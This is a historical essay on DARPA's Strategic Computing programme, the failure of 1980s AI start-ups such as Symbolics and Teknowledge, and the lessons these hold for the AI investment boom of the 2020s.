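Robert Kahn, the head of IPTO, wanted to improve chips, computers and AI software together and then see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, did not think he could sell that to Congress. He believed that every goal needed a target date and milestones to show that the work was on time, according to a passage from the book quoted in the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

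In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper had Lynn Conway rewrite the plan. Conway, a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox, gave the military machines a much larger place. Kahn found the new version "inflammatory" but agreed to supply the time lines, provided that neither his name nor Conway's appeared on it. He asked experts around the country how far their fields could get in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. DARPA already supported most of these experts, so many of the forecasts came from people who could expect to benefit from them.

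Roland and Shiman found that computer scientists welcomed the money but doubted the claims. One editor wrote that the three machines posed "staggering technical challenges". But apart from McDermott's panel in 1984, commentators seemed to regard any exaggeration as DARPA's problem, and did not worry that a failure might damage the whole field.

### How the layers depended on one another

DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), shows the programme as a pyramid. The base was shared services, such as computer networks and a system for making experimental chips. The next layers were better chips, then new kinds of computer, especially parallel ones with many processors. AI software for vision, speech, ordinary language and expert reasoning sat above these. The top layer was the three machines: a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help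 naval commanders manage a battle. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that DARPA chose applications that would appeal to the Army, Air Force and Navy.

Each layer set the requirements for the one below. The vehicle was supposed to travel up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, plan its own route from a digital map, avoid obstacles, and report what it found at its destination. DARPA estimated what this would take by scaling up from laboratory experiments:

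| | Available in 1983 | Needed for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | About 2,000 | About 6,500 |
| Rules applied per second | 50 to 100 | 7,000 |
| Computer instructions per second for vision | 30 to 40 million | 10 to 100 billion |

The computers also had to weigh no more than a few hundred pounds and run on less than a kilowatt.

At 60 km/h, a vehicle whose computer needs ten seconds to interpret a picture travels about 170 metres before it can respond to what the picture shows. A good vision program was therefore useless without a much faster computer, and a parallel computer could not run the program quickly until somebody had worked out how to split it among the processors. Kahn had warned in an earlier draft that this would be harder for AI than for scientific calculation, because the steps an AI program will need often cannot be predicted.

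Roland and Shiman point out that engineers also had to start designing the vehicle before the parts it depended on existed. They could wait for the new technology and miss their deadlines, or meet them with old technology, which would defeat the purpose of the programme.

DARPA planned to spend about $600 million on Strategic Computing over its first five years, including $50 million in the 1984 fiscal year, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. About 60% of the programme's money went to industry, according to the National Research Council. Of the 30 main contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defence companies, which had much more experience of building weapons than of AI research.

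### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clinton Kelly, who managed the three applications, asked vision researchers to suggest a reasonable schedule for the vehicle. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he settled for a schedule that he considered too easy and they considered too hard.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract in August 1984, for $10.6 million over three and a half years. The researchers who were supposed to supply the new vision software got their contracts later, between January 1985 and 1986. DARPA added a demonstration in May 1985, perhaps to have something to show during the budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta therefore built the vehicle mostly from parts it could buy. It was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high, with a video camera at the front.

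| Demonstration | What the vehicle had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a fairly straight road for 1 km, using the camera at least 75% of the way | 1,016 metres in just under 18 minutes, or about 3.5 km/h, using the camera for 86% of the way |
| November 1985 | Drive at up to 10 km/h on straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp bend, then turn round and come back | Passed, though it often behaved erratically |

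This was a big improvement on the Stanford Cart of 1979, though following a road is easier than steering between chairs, as the Cart had done. The vehicle later reached 20 km/h or more on roads, but only about 3 km/h across open country, where the plan had called for 60 km/h.

The vehicle steered by finding the edges of the road in the camera's picture and driving towards the middle. The edges were hard to find on some days because trucks tracked dirt onto the tarmac, trees cast shadows across it, and in autumn the low sun glittered on the pebbles in its surface. The University of Maryland's first road-following program sometimes calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. A second program assumed that the ground was flat, so it failed on hills. A third could handle hills but not bends. A fourth could handle both, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers and couldn't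 be used until better ones were available.

The demonstrations left little time for research. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests. Researchers elsewhere had hoped to try their own programs on the vehicle but could rarely get access to it. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon complained that the scientific goals were giving way to "engineering and demos". His university proposed converting Chevrolet vans into its own test vehicles, the first two for less than $1.2 million. This project became Navlab and continued after DARPA gave up on Martin Marietta's vehicle at the end of 1987.

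Licklider's grants had included no independent test of progress. The milestones gave DARPA one, but Martin Marietta could pass it with software that worked only on the company's own track near Denver.

### The other machines, and speech

The Pilot's Associate consisted of five expert systems that planned missions, monitored faults and threats, suggested tactics, and communicated with the pilot. The Air Force tested the idea but never made the system standard equipment. The battle-management work did better. Its developers set up a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, supplied it with the same data the headquarters received, and let naval officers try each version of the system and ask for changes.

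DARPA had hoped to avoid writing a separate expert system for each of the three machines. It paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop a general-purpose system that could serve all three. It eventually wanted a set of cooperating programs with 30,000 rules, applying 12,000 of them a second. The companies did not get near this, so the teams building the machines had to rely on software written for each task.

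Speech recognition was more successful, partly because DARPA had learned from the dispute over Harpy in 1976. This time its managers and the researchers agreed beforehand on how to test the systems. They held tests every year with the National Bureau of Standards, and each group could quickly copy whatever had worked best for the others. The National Research Council notes that this may also have discouraged unusual ideas. The goal in Kahn's draft was to recognize continuous speech in an office with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the same number Lawrence Roberts had wanted in 1971. By 1990 Dragon Systems, which had DARPA contracts, could demonstrate a 5,000-word system on a personal computer.

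### The cuts of 1987 and 1988

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He thought the agency should "surf", by funding technologies that were already gathering speed, rather than "dog paddle", and he did not believe AI was the next wave. He considered a general-purpose expert system impossible with the knowledge available at the time, and he moved to end the contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. Pamela McCorduck wrote that he cut AI "deeply and brutally".

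The federal figures give a more complicated picture. The first row of this table is the National Research Council's totals for AI research including Strategic Computing, minus its totals excluding it.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research under Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| DARPA's basic AI research | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

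Strategic Computing's spending on AI fell by about a fifth in 1987. If the figures use fiscal years, as federal budgets usually do, 1987 ended before Schwartz arrived, so he cannot have been responsible. The general budget cuts under President Reagan, which Haigh mentions in Communications of the ACM, are a likelier cause. In 1988 the programme's AI spending recovered almost completely, while DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by 18%. Schwartz may have made that cut. It would have affected university groups most, because they did much of the basic research, but the figures do not show how much each group lost.

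The series also stops in 1988, so it would miss any cuts that took effect later. The National Research Council warns that the division between basic and applied research was somewhat arbitrary. Even so, the figures do not support the idea that DARPA suddenly stopped paying for AI in 1987. The agency reduced its support for basic research and dropped some prominent projects, while its total spending on AI went up slightly.

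The programme's original goal disappeared. A revised plan in 1987 listed machine intelligence under software instead of giving it its own level of the pyramid. By the early 1990s DARPA was putting its effort into "high performance computing", which meant very fast machines for scientific problems such as weather forecasting.

### Did DART pay for the programme?

The strongest financial defence of DARPA's spending on AI is a program called DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. To move an army overseas, planners have to decide which people, vehicles and supplies will travel on which ship or aircraft, from which port and on which day. If one ship is late, they may have to change hundreds of other journeys. DART could plan the movement of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo, and did in hours what had taken weeks. The American military began using it around the time of the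 1991 Gulf War.

Roland and Shiman write that DART saved the Defense Department more than the whole of Strategic Computing had cost. *ARPA and SCI*, a long review of their book, notes that the article they cite, published by Hedberg in 2002, contains an even bolder claim. Hedberg cites Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, as the source for the claim that DART paid back thirty years of the agency's investment in AI within a few months. In another common version, this took until 1995.

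To repay thirty years of investment in AI, the savings would have had to be considerably more than $735 million, since DARPA spent about that much from 1984 to 1988 alone, by the National Research Council's figures. But the war cost about $61 billion, so a saving of $1 billion would have been less than 2% of the total. The claim is therefore possible, though a program for planning transport could affect only part of that cost.

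The evidence for the claim is weak. It is a remark by Reis, the head of the agency that paid for DART, and no supporting calculation was published. Nobody can check whether he was counting money that the military really saved or putting a value on moving troops faster. *ARPA and SCI* adds that such a quick return might mainly show how inefficient the earlier planning had been. DART also drew on planning research from before 1983, so Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit. DART was valuable and may have saved a lot of money, but it was a scheduling tool, not the machine intelligence that DARPA had set out to build.

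### Badly connected, or too early?

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", producing good parts but never joining them into a working whole. Researchers built parallel computers with thousands of processors, and some of these machines sold. The chip-making service, MOSIS, let students and professors e-mail a design and get back a working chip within about two months. It handled nearly 1,900 projects in 1989. But the expert systems could not make use of the faster machines. Changes of management did not help, since DARPA had seven directors between 1983 and 1993, including one acting director.

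*ARPA and SCI* puts more weight on timing. It argues that most of the goals were reasonable but could not have been reached in the 1980s. The fast computers arrived more or less as promised, but no amount of speed would have enabled hand-written rules to interpret a road covered in shadows. Neural networks could eventually do it, but not with the computers and data of the 1980s. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon did train a small network to steer Navlab from the example of a human driver. DARPA returned to the problem in 2004 with a series of races for driverless cars, and engineers from those races went on to develop driverless taxis.

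This argument defends the goals well, but not the plan, which promised results by particular dates. More time would not have been enough, because DARPA was mainly paying for methods other than the ones that eventually worked. The argument also weakens Roland and Shiman's explanation, since better coordination could not have connected the vehicle to a vision system that nobody knew how to build.

The two historians nearly accept this themselves. They write that the programme "went where the technology allowed", and that Kahn's approach looks more realistic in retrospect than Cooper's. They recommend that an agency doing research this basic should develop a broad range of technologies and leave others to combine them. Kahn had wanted something similar in 1983, but Cooper may have been right that Congress would not have paid for it.

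## When and why the AI start-ups failed

Most of the start-ups that sold AI software and machines got into serious difficulty between 1987 and the early 1990s. Only one well-known company clearly failed in 1984, the year some accounts give for the collapse. The start-ups sold to DARPA's contractors and to banks, airlines and factories. Unlike DARPA, which could pay for ten years of Strategic Computing without selling anything, they needed customers every year.

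### Dating the collapse

Phillips (1999) followed about a dozen of the companies through press reports and more than twenty interviews for her MIT master's thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Her supervisor, Patrick Winston, had been a technical adviser to one of the companies, Gold Hill. Most of the details in the table come from her thesis, and those on the last years of IntelliCorp, Teknowledge and Inference come from Senator. Revenue is the highest yearly figure available, which may not be the true peak. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

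| Company and main product | Founded | Stock offering | Highest known revenue | First serious trouble | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics: Lisp machines | 1980 | 1984 | Over $100 million (1986) | Losses from 1987 | Bankrupt in 1993 |
| Lisp Machines Inc.: Lisp machines | 1979 | None | — | 1987 | Bankrupt in 1987 |
| Thinking Machines: parallel computers | 1983 | None | — | Early 1990s | Bankrupt in 1994 |
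| IntelliCorp: expert-system shells | 1980 | 1983 | $22 million (1989) | No profit after 1989 | Sold its assets in 2019 |
| Teknowledge: expert-system shells | 1981 | 1986 | $14 million (1988) | Layoffs and a $10 million loss in 1988 | Merged around the end of 1988; closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| Inference: expert-system shells | 1979 | 1995 | — | Lived on consulting, 1988–90 | Another company bought it in 1999 |
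| Carnegie Group: expert systems for industry | 1983 | 1995 | — | President resigned in 1987; a fifth of staff laid off in 1992 | Logica bought it in 1998 |
| Applied Expert Systems: financial planning | 1983 | None | $8–9 million | Lost its main client in the late 1980s | Moved into network software |
| Palladian: advice for managers | 1984 | None | About $3 million | Founder resigned in 1987 | Closed in 1989 |
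| Gold Hill: Lisp for personal computers | 1984 | None | — | Staff down from 85 to 21 by March 1990, then to 10 | Employees bought it |
| Lucid: Lisp for workstations | 1984 | None | $5 million | Early 1990s | Sold in pieces in 1994 |
| Symantec in its first form: questions to databases in English | 1982 | None | — | 1984 | A smaller company bought it in 1984 |

1984 was a good year for most of these companies. Gold Hill, Lucid and Palladian all started that year. DEC paid $2 million for a tenth of the Carnegie Group, which was about a year old, and General Motors paid $3 million for 11% of Teknowledge. Those prices valued the two companies at about $20 million and $27 million.

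Symantec was the exception. Gary Hendrix, a language researcher from SRI, had founded it to sell a program that answered typed English questions about a database. In 1984 the company found that it could not get the program, written for DEC minicomputers, to run on a personal computer. A smaller firm, C&E Software, bought Symantec, kept its name and later turned it into a large seller of security software. Hendrix had worked at Machine Intelligence Corporation, which Charles Rosen and others from SRI had started in 1978 to sell vision systems to factories. That company was short of money by the early 1980s. Someone who mainly knew the AI companies around SRI could therefore have remembered 1984 as a year of failure.

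Newspapers also reported doubts around that time. Phillips found a San Francisco Chronicle article from February 1985 reporting that AI was out of favour with venture capitalists. By August the same paper listed AI among the areas most likely to grow fast. The whole software business had a poor year in 1985, and the Artificial Intelligence Corporation of Massachusetts, which sold a mainframe program similar to Symantec's, postponed its version for personal computers. But these setbacks were small, and investors were enthusiastic again by 1986.

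The AI industry did not collapse in 1984. Sales of expert systems reached $74 million in 1985, and in 1986 forecasters expected $800 million by 1990. That would have required growth of about 61% a year, which nobody would have predicted for an industry that had just collapsed. The table leaves out dozens of smaller firms, and some of them may have closed in 1984 without anyone writing about it. The claim of a collapse most likely comes from the warning at that year's Austin panel.

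The usual date of 1987 is much better. Phillips writes that many of the companies first got into trouble early that year, when government agencies lost interest in funding their projects. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt, and the heads of Palladian and the Carnegie Group resigned. Gabriel (2024), in *AI*, puts the start of the winter in 1988. He had founded Lucid, so he was well placed to see when customers stopped buying.

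The decline that began in 1987 was quick for the makers of Lisp machines but took several more years for the software companies. IntelliCorp had its best year in 1989, with a profit of almost $1 million. Investors had not given up on AI in 1987, since in June 1990 the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, which by then also sold expert-system software, raised $21.4 million on the stock market at a valuation of $80 million.

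### Lisp machines against ordinary workstations

A variable in a Lisp program can hold a number, a list or any other type of value. Each value therefore has a tag that identifies its type, which the computer has to check while the program is running. Before adding two values, an ordinary processor had to test that both were numbers, which could make a simple addition take five times as long. A Symbolics machine did the tests and the addition at the same time and discarded the answer if a test failed. It also had special circuits for finding memory that the program no longer needed.

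Researchers had good reasons to want a Lisp machine in 1980. The PDP-10, the shared computer that most AI laboratories used, suited Lisp because one of its 36-bit words could hold two addresses, and a Lisp list uses two addresses for each item. But an 18-bit address can refer to only 262,144 words of memory, and AI programs were outgrowing that. A Lisp machine gave one person more memory and a whole processor.

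But general-purpose chips were improving very fast. Phillips uses the common rule that their speed doubles every eighteen months. If a Lisp machine is five times as fast as an ordinary computer and is never improved, ordinary computers need 2.3 doublings, or about three and a half years, to catch up. A lead of that size in early 1984 would have disappeared by the middle of 1987.

Symbolics and its rivals improved their machines, but they had far fewer customers to share the cost of designing a new processor. The table assumes that their machines doubled in speed in three years, while ordinary workstations became four times as fast. It keeps prices fixed at $70,000, the price of Symbolics's first model, and $20,000, a round figure for an ordinary workstation. It measures speed at running Lisp, with the 1984 workstation counted as 1.

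| | 1984 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp machine at $70,000: speed | 5 | 10 |
| Ordinary workstation at $20,000: speed | 1 | 4 |
| Lisp machine: speed per $10,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary workstation: speed per $10,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In 1984 a Lisp machine gave about 40% more speed for the money than a workstation. By 1987 the workstation was the better value, although the Lisp machine was still two and a half times as fast. A manager with three programmers could buy each of them a workstation for less than the price of one Lisp machine.

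These are assumptions rather than measurements, and they probably make the Lisp machine look better than it was, because programs do more than add numbers. By 1987 some ordinary workstations ran Lisp as fast as the more expensive Lisp machines. But customers were also paying for the tools that came with a Lisp machine. Gabriel thought the machines were powerful and easy to program. He staffed Lucid largely with mathematicians and musicians, and found that even people who had never used Lisp learned it quickly.

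AI groups with fast workstations still needed good Lisp software. In the early 1980s Lisp programmers used several diverging versions of the language, and DARPA wanted to pay for only one. Gabriel, a former programmer at McCarthy's laboratory, got the rival groups to agree on a standard called Common Lisp. He then founded Lucid to write a version for ordinary computers. By his account, every workstation and mainframe maker except Tektronix sold Lucid's version.

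Symbolics had helped to create this competitor. Phillips reports that in 1983 it laid off a group of programmers to save money. They had been writing a version of Lisp for other companies' computers, and they took their experience to Lucid. Symbolics also made a deal with Gold Hill, which had sold more than 6,000 copies of its Lisp for personal computers by 1986. Symbolics hoped that Gold Hill's customers would try Lisp cheaply and then buy a dedicated Lisp machine. But the deal also let a customer connect several personal computers to a single Symbolics machine instead of buying more Symbolics machines.

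Some buyers could not use a Lisp machine at any price. NASA's Johnson Space Center was using ART, Inference's program for building expert systems, and wanted to run those systems in Mission Control. ART ran on Lisp machines, and NASA had strict rules about which computers it allowed there. So NASA wrote its own version, called CLIPS, for ordinary computers. Inference lost the sale, and NASA licensed CLIPS to other organisations for very little, in competition with ART.

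Half a billion dollars looks more like the total sales of Lisp machines than the sales of one year, though a common account is that an industry worth that much disappeared in a single year. By 1988 there were perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines in the world. At $70,000 each, they would have brought in about $490 million over eight or nine years. This is only a rough check, because prices varied a lot and the companies also sold software and repairs.

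### The cost of keeping an expert system correct

XCON, DEC's program for checking orders, grew from about 850 rules at the end of 1980 to about 6,200 by 1987. DEC's staff changed roughly half of the rules every year, or about twelve every working day, as the company brought out new products. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, compared with twelve for XCON in 1980.

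Changing XCON's rules was risky because the program used the more specific rule when more than one matched. An engineer who added a rule with one extra condition might stop an older rule from firing where it had been correct. A set of 850 rules contains about 361,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. The rules in most pairs could not interfere with each other, because each rule worked only during its own part of the job, but nobody could check all the remaining pairs by hand.

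DEC could afford the cost. If each of the 59 people cost the company $100,000 a year, a generous guess, the total was about $6 million, a small part of the $40 million a year that DEC claimed to save. But if the $40 million was the total for six years, XCON saved only about $6.7 million a year. DEC employed fewer people on maintenance in those years, but at the 1989 staffing level, maintenance would have used up nearly all of the saving.

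A company with a smaller problem had much less to gain. If a program saved a bank $200,000 a year but needed two full-time specialists, their wages could use up the savings. The boom had also pushed up what these specialists earned. Haigh writes that companies bought systems to automate expertise and then found they had to hire new experts to maintain them.

Maintenance also had to make up for gaps in expert systems' knowledge. Senator calls the systems brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at the edge of their subject or beyond it. John McCarthy gave an example in 1984. If a doctor reported to MYCIN, the Stanford program for blood infections, that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would already have died of dehydration. A human doctor would know to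 treat the diarrhoea, but MYCIN had no rule for doing so and could not detect that one was missing.

MYCIN did represent uncertainty. One of its rules, which Gabriel quotes, concludes that an organism with a certain appearance that grows without air is probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.6, the program adds 0.6 of the remaining 0.4 and gets 0.84. This is reasonable if the rules rely on separate evidence, but if both rely on the same laboratory test, the certainty rises without any new evidence.

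Critics complained that programmers adjusted these numbers until the answers came out right. This can work for cases the programmer has tried, but it gives little reason to trust the program on unusual ones. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl of the University of California at Los Angeles worked out a sounder method based on probability theory. He published the main book about it in 1988, too late for most of the products that companies had already bought.

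Senator adds that even a correct program might save little time. Diagnosis, for example, is only a small part of a doctor's work. If it takes 10% of the day, a perfect diagnosis program can save at most 10% of the doctor's time, and less if somebody has to type in the symptoms. XCON was unusual because checking orders was a technical editor's whole job.

### Selling empty shells

Venture capitalists liked shells because a company could sell the same program many times at almost no extra cost. But customers had to fill the shells with their own rules, and most needed a lot of help.

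IntelliCorp's shell, KEE, cost about $60,000. The company ran apprenticeships to teach customers to use it, at three times the usual price for training. Even so, IntelliCorp's own engineers built most of the successful applications or helped closely with them. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge earned half its revenue from services and only a quarter from software sales. In 1986, custom work made up 90% of the Carnegie Group's revenue.

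Consulting kept some of the companies alive. Inference's consulting unit earned all of the company's profit from 1988 to 1990. But a consulting firm has to hire more people to do more work, so it grows slowly, and investors had paid for companies that would grow like software companies. Teknowledge, for example, went public in March 1986 at $13 a share, 81 times its yearly earnings per share.

The price of shells then fell sharply. Teknowledge had undercut KEE with M.1, a simpler shell for personal computers that cost about $12,000. By 1988 Paperback Software was selling a shell for $99. Teknowledge sued because it thought the product was too much like its own. The $99 shell was less powerful than KEE, but customers could now find out for almost nothing whether an expert system would be useful.

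Companies that sold finished programs avoided some of these problems but had others. Palladian put the knowledge of MIT business professors into a program for planning factory operations and charged $136,000 a copy. Palladian sold few copies, and in 1987 the Carnegie Group bought the whole product for $30,000. Carnegie adapted it for personal computers, and by 1990 a copy cost $4,000.

### A small market that depended on grants

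Many of the companies' customers were laboratories and defence contractors spending government money. Lucid sold mainly to research laboratories and DARPA projects. Phillips argues that this spending created an artificial market for expert-system tools and gave the wrong companies an advantage. Firms with friends at MIT, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon won the early government contracts and were slow to learn what private customers wanted.

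Inference had fewer such friends. Its founders worked near Los Angeles and had no strong ties to the three universities. They found it hard to get DARPA work, so they looked for private customers. In 1986 Inference agreed to build a program for American Express that helped staff decide whether to approve unusual purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. Higher productivity alone gave American Express a yearly return of 45 to 67% on its investment in the finished program.

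Changes in government spending can explain only part of what happened in 1987. Spending on AI under Strategic Computing fell by about a fifth that year, which fits Phillips's account, but it recovered in 1988 while the companies kept weakening. The total also doesn't show who was buying. A defence contractor that had bought Lisp machines and shells in 1985 to learn about AI might not need more of them in 1988, even if DARPA was paying it just as much.

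Companies with private customers could be equally vulnerable if they had only a few. Applied Expert Systems had developed PlanPower, a program for financial planners, with the insurer Travelers. When Congress abolished many tax shelters in the 1980s, Travelers left that business, and the start-up's revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million in a day, even though the program had worked as promised. IntelliCorp and Texas Instruments similarly lost a project for setting airline fares when Northwest Orient merged with another airline and its managers stopped the work because they considered it a distraction.

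The Carnegie Group's largest customers also owned much of the company. By 1991 outside investors, including DEC, Texas Instruments, Ford and the telephone company US West, held 55% of its shares. DEC and Texas Instruments wanted products they could sell, while Ford and US West wanted programs they could use, so Carnegie had trouble deciding what to make. In 1992 it lost its defence business, which had brought in 40% of its revenue. In 1996 a telecommunications client that accounted for 30% of revenue cancelled its contract.

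### What insiders say about the management

Phillips puts much of the blame on founders who came from universities and thought that customers would pay for clever technology. Salespeople explained how a program reasoned instead of asking what the customer needed. Teknowledge hired its sales staff straight from business school and had no time to prepare a proper demonstration for them. They showed companies a program that recommended a wine to go with a meal, which did not impress them. Teknowledge also developed a more powerful shell, S.1, that could not use anything a customer had written for its cheaper one, M.1. Customers who outgrew M.1 had to start again and might as well consider a competitor's product.

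Carl Wolf, who ran Gold Hill from 1985, thought the main problem was that AI products were "selling to people who are very, very smart," and there were few such people.

Gabriel writes that to raise money without giving away most of his company, he had to persuade investors that it would make them very rich. He and his main co-founder therefore worked out the most outrageous predictions of market size "that didn't revolt us as scientists". Other founders presumably did the same, and each could then cite the others' predictions as evidence. Forecasts published in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips gives the actual figure as about $400 million, though she warns that respectable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year.

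The companies also found it hard to work together. In about 1987, when Lucid was renting its offices from IntelliCorp, Gabriel offered to adapt Lucid's software so that IntelliCorp's products would run better for the two companies' shared customers. By Gabriel's account, IntelliCorp's chief executive, Tom Kehler, flatly refused. Kehler thought that Lucid could only grow by competing with IntelliCorp, and said that capitalism was based on non-cooperation. This is only Gabriel's side of the story, and Kehler may have reasonably feared a competitor, but IntelliCorp's customers would have been better off if he had agreed.

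The insiders disagree most about Lisp. Philip Cooper, who founded Palladian, said afterwards that his company had depended on it for too long. Corporate computer departments used languages such as COBOL and C, and few had anyone who could connect a Lisp program to the company's databases. Gabriel thinks the AI companies used Lisp as an excuse, because there were plenty of good versions for ordinary computers by 1987. He had founded a Lisp company and was hardly neutral, but he is right about when those versions were available.

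Phillips sides with Cooper and writes that companies that gave up Lisp early did better than those that delayed, and she gives Teknowledge as an example of delay. Her own history of Teknowledge contradicts this. At the end of 1985 it became the first of the large expert-system companies to abandon Lisp for C, and within three years it was laying off staff and losing $10 million a year. IntelliCorp kept KEE in Lisp longer than most and made a profit until 1989. Lisp certainly made the programs harder to install, but abandoning it did not prevent Teknowledge's losses.

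Phillips's better example is Neuron Data, a California company with French founders, which wrote its shell in C and sold it for Macintoshes, personal computers and workstations. It eventually had more than 10,000 licences in use and outlasted most of its rivals. But one of her interviewees recalled that even Neuron Data's customers built impressive applications and never put them into service.

People gave all these explanations after the companies had failed, which weakens them. Many successful software companies also had inexperienced founders and exaggerated forecasts, but people don't look for the causes of failure in companies that succeeded.

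### Which explanation fits best

The displacement of special hardware explains the failure of Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which would have lost most of their advantage even if every expert system had succeeded, but it does not explain the failure of the software companies. Lucid sold software that let customers run the same AI programs on cheaper machines, so it should have done very well if that was all they wanted. But its revenue never exceeded $5 million. Hardware makers lost interest in selling its product when they saw that demand for Lisp was not growing. Lucid could not stay small, because its venture capitalists had invested $15 million and expected a large return. It tried to sell programming tools to C and C++ users instead, and ran out of money.

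XCON and the American Express program were useful and probably very profitable, so people who concluded that the technology itself had failed overstated the case. Phillips writes that companies put very few of the expert systems of the 1980s into regular use, but industry was using several hundred of them by 1986. The systems worked when the task was narrow, the experts could describe it, and mistakes or delays cost enough to justify paying for constant maintenance. Too few tasks met all of these conditions to support dozens of companies.

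In Communications of the ACM, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began with bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both were sold by start-ups with close ties to universities. Relational databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the most successful companies in the world, so academic ties alone do not explain why expert systems failed. Haigh thinks they failed because most companies could not develop the skills to use them well. Databases probably also had an advantage because every company already had records to put in them, whereas an expert system was useless until somebody had spent months interviewing specialists.

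Loss of faith in AI made the decline faster and wider. Haigh, in his Communications of the ACM column on the years after the boom, calls the change brutal. Investors stopped funding AI start-ups as sales fell, and groups inside large companies found that the name "AI" no longer brought them money or respect. This could hurt even a firm whose products worked well. But loss of faith probably did not start the decline. Teknowledge's customers were already buying more help than software in 1985, when the press was still enthusiastic, and the Artificial Intelligence Corporation could still sell shares in 1990.

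The best explanation for the failures is therefore that expert systems cost more to build and maintain than most buyers could recover, and that government spending and optimistic forecasts hid this for several years. Cheaper hardware would have destroyed the Lisp machine business even if expert systems had paid for themselves. Bad management determined which companies failed first and how badly.

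### Rules under other names

Companies kept using programs that apply if-then rules. Senator points out that Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their own products. This put the rules in the same system as the company's data, which solved the problem that had troubled many buyers. Rules also became central to network security, where a program might block a message if it comes from a certain address and requests a certain service.

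Several of the start-ups survived by selling software for specific business uses. Neuron Data stopped using the language of expert systems and sold "business rules" for websites. Inference sold call centres a program that searched for past cases similar to a customer's problem. The program was easy to install and maintain, and the part of the company that sold it went public in 1995. A second part became Brightware, which kept selling ART and also sold software for answering customers' e-mail.

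The investment banker William Janeway had partly expected this. At a conference at MIT in 1983, he said that only some pieces of AI were worth financing, and that they might be "the ones that by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence". The people Phillips interviewed made a similar remark, which gave her thesis its title.

The renaming makes it hard to say how much of the technology disappeared. Sales of expert systems may have fallen partly because companies moved the same work into a database or gave it a new label. Not every program that used if-then rules came from AI, because programmers had used such rules long before anybody sold a shell. But some later products were direct descendants. In the 1990s a Texas company called Trilogy did well with software that checked whether the parts in a customer's order would work together, the job DEC had given to XCON.

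## What the earlier failures say about the boom of the 2020s

In the 1990s companies kept selling rule-based software but stopped calling it AI. About twenty-five years later, researchers who had long called their work "machine learning" or "deep learning" went back to calling it artificial intelligence. Thomas Haigh finds this odd in an industry that usually invents new names for old ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he suggests that the old name returned because everybody knew it from films and novels, while "large language model" sounded technical.

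The name is the same, but several of the causes of the earlier busts are much weaker now.

### Who pays

No single government agency dominates AI funding as ARPA did in the 1960s, because most of the money now comes from companies and investors. Senator quotes a Stanford estimate that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. That is more than eighty times the $1 billion or so that companies put into expert systems in 1985, which would be about $3 billion in 2024 prices.

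But much of this money passes through a few giant cloud-computing companies, called hyperscalers, which build the data centres. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports a European Central Bank finding that most American hyperscalers had negative free cash flow in 2026, because they spent more on AI than their operations brought in. They are borrowing to cover the gap, and some of the debt does not appear on their balance sheets. The bank also cites forecasts that capital spending by the biggest American technology companies could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

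When these companies paid for AI out of their profits, they did not need anyone else's agreement. Now they need lenders, at a time when even the US government pays nearly 5% a year to borrow for ten years. If lenders lose confidence, they could cut off funding to several companies at once, much as ARPA could in the 1970s. AI has far more money than it had then, but its funding still depends on fairly few decisions.

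### Sales and use

The expert-system companies sold mainly to laboratories, defence contractors and a few large firms, and sales of expert systems in 1985 were $74 million. Language-model companies have a much broader market. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading developers, rose from about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025.

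It is harder to tell how much customers benefit. Senator cites a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function, but that would include a company where one department uses a chatbot. He also cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' trial projects with generative AI were failing. Both figures can be right, since AI is easy to try. Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, describes companies stuck in "pilot purgatory", though an analyst at the research firm Forrester told her that they were revising their plans rather than pulling out. She also reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI would pass $2 trillion in 2026. Gartner's total includes smartphones and personal computers with AI features, so part of it is probably spending that was not previously classed as AI.

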